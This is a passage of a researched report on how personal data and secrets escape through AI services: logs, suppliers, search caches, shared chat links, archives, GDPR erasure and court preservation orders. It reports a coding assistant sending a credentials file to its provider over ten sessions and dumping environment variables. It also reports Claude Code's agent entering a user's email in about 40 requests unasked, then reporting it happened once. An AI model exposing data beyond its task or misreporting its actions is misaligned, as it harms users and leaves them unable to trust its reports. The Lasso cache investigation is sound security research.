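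The clerk controls only the first row, and her employer may not know that some of the others exist. Cybernews reports that providers commonly keep prompts for days, months or indefinitely to support operations, training or abuse monitoring. When a company like MiniMax says it has deleted its copies, outsiders can't easily check.

Engineers keep logs to find faults and seldom think of them as a store of customers' secrets. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an AI app maker that left its log database open to the internet without a password. The database held users' prompts from the company's three popular apps and tokens that could be used to log in. It kept only two to seven days of logs, but anyone who returned every other day could have collected everything.

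Data can also escape through suppliers of support software. TechRadar's *I’m a cybersecurity professional*, an opinion piece by an employee of the password manager LastPass, describes a breach at an analytics company that OpenAI used. It exposed the names, email addresses and browser details of some of OpenAI's business users. The piece does not mention prompts among the stolen data, but some suppliers do receive them. For example, some chatbot websites sent conversation text to Microsoft Clarity.

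### Assistants that sent the data out themselves

In Dragos's test, people deliberately put the secrets into the prompts, but a coding assistant can also put real secrets there without being asked. TechRadar describes a case that NordLayer found with the same monitoring product that caught the Confluence workaround. A quality assurance engineer had asked an assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file containing the access token it needed. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

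The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to the outside company that ran the model. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it exposed even more data by retrieving all of the computer's environment variables, settings in which programs often keep passwords. Eventually it recognized the problem and advised replacing the credentials.

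Nobody attacked this company, and the assistant had permission to read the file. A program that gave the assistant only the token it needed would have prevented most of the exposure. NordLayer recommends a similar measure, keeping valuable passwords in a separate vault. It doesn't report whether the AI company stored the passwords or whether anyone misused them.

A journalist writing for the South Korean news site OhmyNews had a smaller leak that was harder to undo. The journalist had told Claude Code to find research papers and download the free ones. Claude Code later reported that one of its agents had entered the journalist's email address in a search service without being told to, and that this had happened only once. The access records showed about 40 such requests to several services. One service required an address, but OpenAlex and Crossref accept requests without one and handle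 them a little faster if an address is included.

The journalist called the false count a lie. It may have been a mistake, since the assistant had delegated the search to another agent and perhaps had an incomplete record of what that agent did. Either way, a user who relied on the report would have underestimated the leak by a factor of about forty. The journalist found no way to delete the address from the service that had received it. An email address is not very sensitive, and a researcher might well have entered it willingly, but the assistant would presumably have filled in a phone number or home address just as readily if the form had asked.

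### What rotation can and can't repair

The coding assistant was right to advise replacing the passwords. Replacing a password or key, also called rotation, means issuing a new one, switching every program to it, and then canceling the old one. After that, it doesn't matter how many companies have copies of the old one or whether they delete them.

Owners have to disable a leaked key quickly, though. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that in 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately left an AWS key in a public code repository, and attackers began trying it within minutes. Amazon warned Permiso about the key the same day but didn't restrict it until August 1, 37 days later. The heaviest use came about 40 days after the leak, when strangers ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days, so the restriction doesn't seem to have stopped them.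 Permiso left the key active on purpose, but an owner who overlooked the warning would have been in the same position.

Many owners leave exposed keys active. ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found* reports that Truffle Security, which looks for leaked credentials, searched a public archive of web pages from December 2024 and found 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked. Permiso's test and the archive both date from 2024, and neither shows how long a leaked key typically keeps working.

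In the more recent Dragos case, the earliest breach began in mid-July 2026, and OpenRouter announced its notices to customers on November 22. A customer whose password passed through the breached host in July may have had no reason to change it for four months. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* advises anyone who has sent secrets through third-party AI hosts since July to replace them now. A company can shorten the time a leaked key stays in use by replacing keys on a schedule, whether or not it suspects a leak. A key that expires after an hour would have been useless to thieves who took several hours to try it.

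Rotation also doesn't undo what an attacker did with the key in the meantime. The thieves in Dragos's test tried to create their own users in the AWS accounts, and canceling the original key would not necessarily have locked out any users they created. If somebody had used the human resources token from the coding assistant's file, replacing it would have blocked further access, but they would still have had the personnel records.

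A clinic can't replace a leaked diagnosis the way it can replace a password. A home address remains correct until the person moves, and a manager's salary of 90,000 is still roughly right after the next raise. The warning system also works less well for this kind of data, because a stranger can read a medical record without logging in anywhere or setting off an alarm. Filters that strip passwords from outgoing prompts look for known formats, and a diagnosis doesn't have one. A clinic that wants to be sure has to leave the diagnosis out of the prompt or run the model on its own computers, which is Moore's first recommendation but expensive, according to Cybernews.

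## Search caches, shared links and archives that outlast withdrawal

When a diagnosis or an address gets onto a public web page, the owner usually takes the page down. But search engines, archives and researchers may have copied the page while it was up, and an assistant can answer from one of those copies.

### Private repositories that Copilot could still read

Programmers store code on GitHub in repositories, which the owner can make public or private. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, began investigating in August 2024 after a LinkedIn post claimed that ChatGPT was exposing private repositories. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) found that the repository in the post had once been public. ChatGPT searched the web through Microsoft's Bing, which still listed it. ChatGPT had only the repository's name and made up the contents.

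Lasso then found one of its own repositories in Bing. It had briefly been public by mistake, and GitHub now showed outsiders an error page. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave nothing from it, while Copilot returned its actual contents.

A search engine's crawlers save copies of web pages in a cache, which the engine uses to answer queries. When Copilot searches Bing, the saved text can enter the model's context. GitHub's access control doesn't apply, because the file isn't requested from GitHub. Synced connectors can similarly rely on outdated permissions, but their next sync can correct them. Bing's crawler could at best revisit the page and get an error. Lasso was working from outside Microsoft's systems, so the cache's role is an inference, though a likely one.

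To see how common this was, Lasso listed repositories that organizations had made public at some point in 2024 and checked which were no longer public. It used Bing's cache to recover material from 20,580 of the missing repositories, which belonged to 16,290 organizations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft, which owns Bing. The material included more than 300 passwords, keys and tokens, or roughly one for every 70 repositories.

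Lasso called the repositories "private" in its headline, which makes the finding sound a little worse than it was. All of them had been public, many presumably on purpose, and some owners may have closed them for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable, which is reasonable for code that a company published deliberately but not for code it published by mistake. Lasso told the affected organizations to replace any exposed keys, but that doesn't remove the copies of the code.

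Microsoft removed the link in Bing's results that opened the saved version of a page, and it closed the web address that served those versions. According to Lasso's research post, this happened within two weeks of Lasso's report. However, a Lasso press release (2025) dates the report to November 2024 and the change to January 2025, so the timing is uncertain.

The change stopped people from opening the cache, but Copilot could still use it. On January 14, 2025, after the change, Lasso asked Copilot about a tool at the center of a lawsuit in which Microsoft accused a group of building software to get around the safeguards on its AI services. The tool's repository was no longer on GitHub, but Copilot supplied the code. Lasso doesn't report a later fix. An effective fix would have to delete the saved pages, or at least check whether the original is still public before Copilot uses the copy.

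### How a share link becomes a public page

Lasso's repository was public by accident, whereas users make shared chats public themselves by pressing a button, often without understanding that it does this.

A chatbot's share button puts a copy of the conversation on a web page with a long, random address. Anyone with the address can open the page without logging in. A search engine can find the address in a list that the site supplies or in a link that somebody posts on a forum. Strangers can then find the page by searching for words in it.

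In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a shared link to a chat could also choose to let search engines find it. The option was off by default and came with a disclaimer, yet Google indexed more than 4,500 shared chats, some of them highly personal (Fortune, 2025). *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that users ticked the box without appreciating the consequences. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reported on August 5 that OpenAI had removed the option. The company told users that the risk of accidental sharing outweighed the benefit and that it was working to remove the indexed chats from search results (Search Engine Land).

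Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had no such box. Forbes (2025) reported on August 20 that Grok's share button also made each page available to search engines, without any warning. Google estimated it had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Earlier that summer, the newsletter Digital Digging had noticed Grok chats quickly disappearing from Google, so the removals had either stopped or covered only a small part of the total.

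### The copies that scrapers and archives kept

OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's results, according to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025). But 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had scraped (copied with a program) about twice that many, including what appeared to be the texts of non-disclosure agreements. These numbers don't conflict with Fortune's 4,500 because they measure different things, and a reporter's search finds only some of what Google holds.

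Digital Digging and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur then found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. The conversations stayed readable there after the originals were gone. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that the archive would probably honor a request from OpenAI to exclude its share pages, but that OpenAI had not made one. A further count in 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* included other companies' chatbots.

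The archive's copies of the ChatGPT chats eventually seemed to disappear. Hakan wrote in *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* that he could no longer reach them. By then the Washington Post had its own copies. According to the newspaper's description of its method, quoted by aritang, it downloaded 93,268 conversations from the archive using a list compiled by the researcher Henk van Ess. The newspaper's article *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for* drew on about half of them.

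Academics made another copy, and anyone can download it. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 conversations from five chatbots, 102,740 of them from ChatGPT. They used the Wayback Machine to find the addresses of shared pages, then collected the conversations with an automated browser. Removing the pages from Google's results would not have stopped this method, because delisting a page doesn't close it. The researchers are still adding new conversations.

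Yan and colleagues used software to strip out names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, then had a language model audit the result. This is far more care than a casual scraper takes, but it can't remove everything that identifies a person. Digital Digging describes an archived chat, critical of an authoritarian government, in which context alone could identify the author, even after a filter had removed names and numbers.

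The dataset was still in use a year after OpenAI withdrew the search option. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, used a version downloaded on August 1, 2026. That version contained 129,584 conversations, 94,086 of them from ChatGPT. If a user deleted a shared chat, people who already have the dataset would not be notified.

### Claude's shared chats in July 2026

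In the last weekend of July 2026, Reddit users found that a simple search also brought up shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* puts the number at 200 or more. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*). Claude chats had also turned up in search results in September 2025.

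Anthropic said that it gives search engines no list of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links, so a chat becomes searchable only after somebody posts its link where a search engine can see it. This is probably true, and it makes the case milder than Grok's, but it is less help to people mentioned in the chat who never chose to share anything. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) says that users treat a public link as "a private handoff."

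Anthropic had also tried to keep search engines out, but a technical mistake seems to have weakened the attempt. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to visit certain pages. It can also add a "noindex" instruction to a page, which tells search engines not to list it, but a crawler has to visit the page to see that instruction. Search Engine Journal checked Claude's share pages on July 27 and found both in place, so robots.txt kept Google from reading the noindex instruction. Google could still list a page without visiting it if it had found the address elsewhere.

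Accounts of this differ slightly. Antena 3's *Cum să îți păstrezi conversațiile din Claude și fișierele Google private*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, cites WIRED as finding that many of the listed chats had no noindex tag. Anthropic may have added the noindex instruction that weekend, or the two outlets may have checked different places, since the instruction can be in the page itself or in the headers the server sends with it.

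Search engines stopped showing the chats at different times. WIRED found that Google had stopped while Bing still reported about 612 results. According to Antena 3, neither showed any by Tuesday morning. On Monday, Axios could still use Google to find artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. They included business plans and a plan for running a clinical trial. Reporters at The Guardian tried a similar search on Google Drive and also found many sensitive files, some from as early as 2003.

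### One address and the right to erasure

Suppose a stranger asks ChatGPT where a certain woman in Lyon lives. ChatGPT finds her address on the web and gives it, as it did with Novak's. The stranger shares the chat, and other people copy the shared page before she finds out.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to erasure in Article 17. She can object to OpenAI's use of her address, and OpenAI then has to erase it unless it has an overriding reason to keep it. It normally has a month to respond, or three in complicated cases. The shared page would probably come down. (If ChatGPT had learned the address in training, taking it out of the model's weights would be much harder.)

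Two further rules deal with copies. Article 19 requires a company that erases data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name those recipients if the person asks. This works when the company knows who the recipients are, such as suppliers that receive chat logs. If the company has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

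Both duties require OpenAI to pass on a message, but neither makes it responsible for what the recipients do next. OpenAI also can't write to readers it can't identify, and a visitor to a public page leaves little more than an IP address. But OpenAI does know about the Internet Archive, and it learned from Digital Digging's report exactly what was there. Asking the archive to remove the share pages looks like a reasonable step.

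| Copy of her address | Whom she can ask | What the request can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The shared page | OpenAI | OpenAI deletes the page and may have to alert others that hold copies |
| Search results | Google, Bing and others, one by one | The page stops appearing in searches for her name, but stays online |
| The Wayback Machine's copy | The Internet Archive | The archive hides it, if it agrees |
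| A research dataset | The researchers or the site that hosts it | Future downloads leave her out, but earlier ones don't change |
| A screenshot on a stranger's phone | The stranger | Very little, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal use |

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law requires a search engine to remove the results described in the search row from its European versions, but not worldwide. Google points out in MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* that it can't take a page off the web and that other search engines may still show it.

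The dataset row is the least certain. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for scientific research where erasure would seriously harm the work, but deleting one woman's address seems unlikely to do that. It is less clear whether the GDPR binds a university in Indiana at all, and she would first have to discover that she is in the data. Newspapers can rely on a separate exception for freedom of expression.

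Copyright takedown notices, which people often use to get material off American websites, won't help her much, because nobody owns a fact such as an address and she didn't write the conversation. Lasso could send Bing a notice about a cached copy of its code, because it owned the copyright. No such request reaches somebody who has saved the text without telling anyone.

### The court order that kept deleted chats

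A provider may also have to keep text that its users have asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. A few days later, the court refused to reconsider the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

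OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order suspended this deletion for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for developers who use its models through their own software. The order did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu versions, or to customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI kept the saved data apart from its other systems, and only a small legal and security team could open it.

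People affected by the share-link incident who deleted chats in August 2025 did so while the order was in force. The chats disappeared from their accounts, but OpenAI had to keep its record of the answers.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on October 9, ended OpenAI's ongoing preservation duty by agreement as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving output for accounts connected to a list of websites that the publishers had named.

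The European exception depends on where the request came from, so if the stranger who asked about the woman in Lyon was in Texas, it doesn't cover the saved answer with her address. She could invoke Article 17, but that article has an exception for data needed for legal claims, and OpenAI would presumably rely on it. It is doubtful that that exception covers keeping millions of unrelated people's chats. When OpenAI addressed whether the order violated European privacy law, it said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't match its privacy standards.

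Other orders required OpenAI to give chat logs to outside parties. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports a January 5 ruling that OpenAI must give the publishers 20 million anonymized logs. The judge rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These may not be the same logs that the preservation order covered. Anonymizing them helps, but as in ShareChat, a conversation can identify someone without naming them.

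The publishers now say that OpenAI kept too little. *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs. In August, OpenAI denied that it had violated the preservation order.

### Copy protection, watermarks and access logs

Nobody can reliably recall copies, so it would be better to prevent them. Copy-protection programs block certain actions, as SharePoint does under Restricted View, and some can also block screenshots, but none can stop a reader from photographing the screen.

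Text is especially hard to copy-protect because a retyped address is as good as the original, whereas filming a movie off a screen gives a poor copy, which is some deterrent. Copy protection still slows people down, stops careless copying and makes bulk copying harder. It doesn't help on a public share page, which sends its full text to every visitor's computer. A robots.txt file is only a request, which well-behaved crawlers follow and others can ignore.

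Watermarks are meant to show where a copy came from rather than prevent copying. The simplest kind prints the reader's email address faintly across the page, so that a photograph of the page identifies the account that leaked it, though retyping the text removes the mark.

Another kind sits in the choice of words. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding word split the model's vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the software nudges the model toward one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favored half. For a passage of T words with g from that half, the score is

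z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary text scores around zero. If 130 words out of 200 come from the favored half, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2, which ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 passages. This mark survives copying and retyping because it is in the words themselves, though heavy rewording gradually removes it.

A watermark would do little for the woman in Lyon. The software can influence the model's word choice only where several words would do equally well, and there is only one correct way to write her street and postcode. In a longer answer, the watermark would show only that a particular company's model probably wrote the text, which might help her decide whom to complain to. It wouldn't identify the person who copied the text unless the company gave each user a different mark, and it wouldn't delete any copies.

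Access logs help identify who has a copy. If a company can see that three accounts opened a salary sheet before it corrected the permissions, it can ask their owners to delete what they saved, and it can practically meet its Article 19 duty to tell recipients. But a log only records access through the system that keeps it. When Copilot answered questions about Lasso's repository from Bing's cache, no request went to GitHub, so GitHub had nothing to record.
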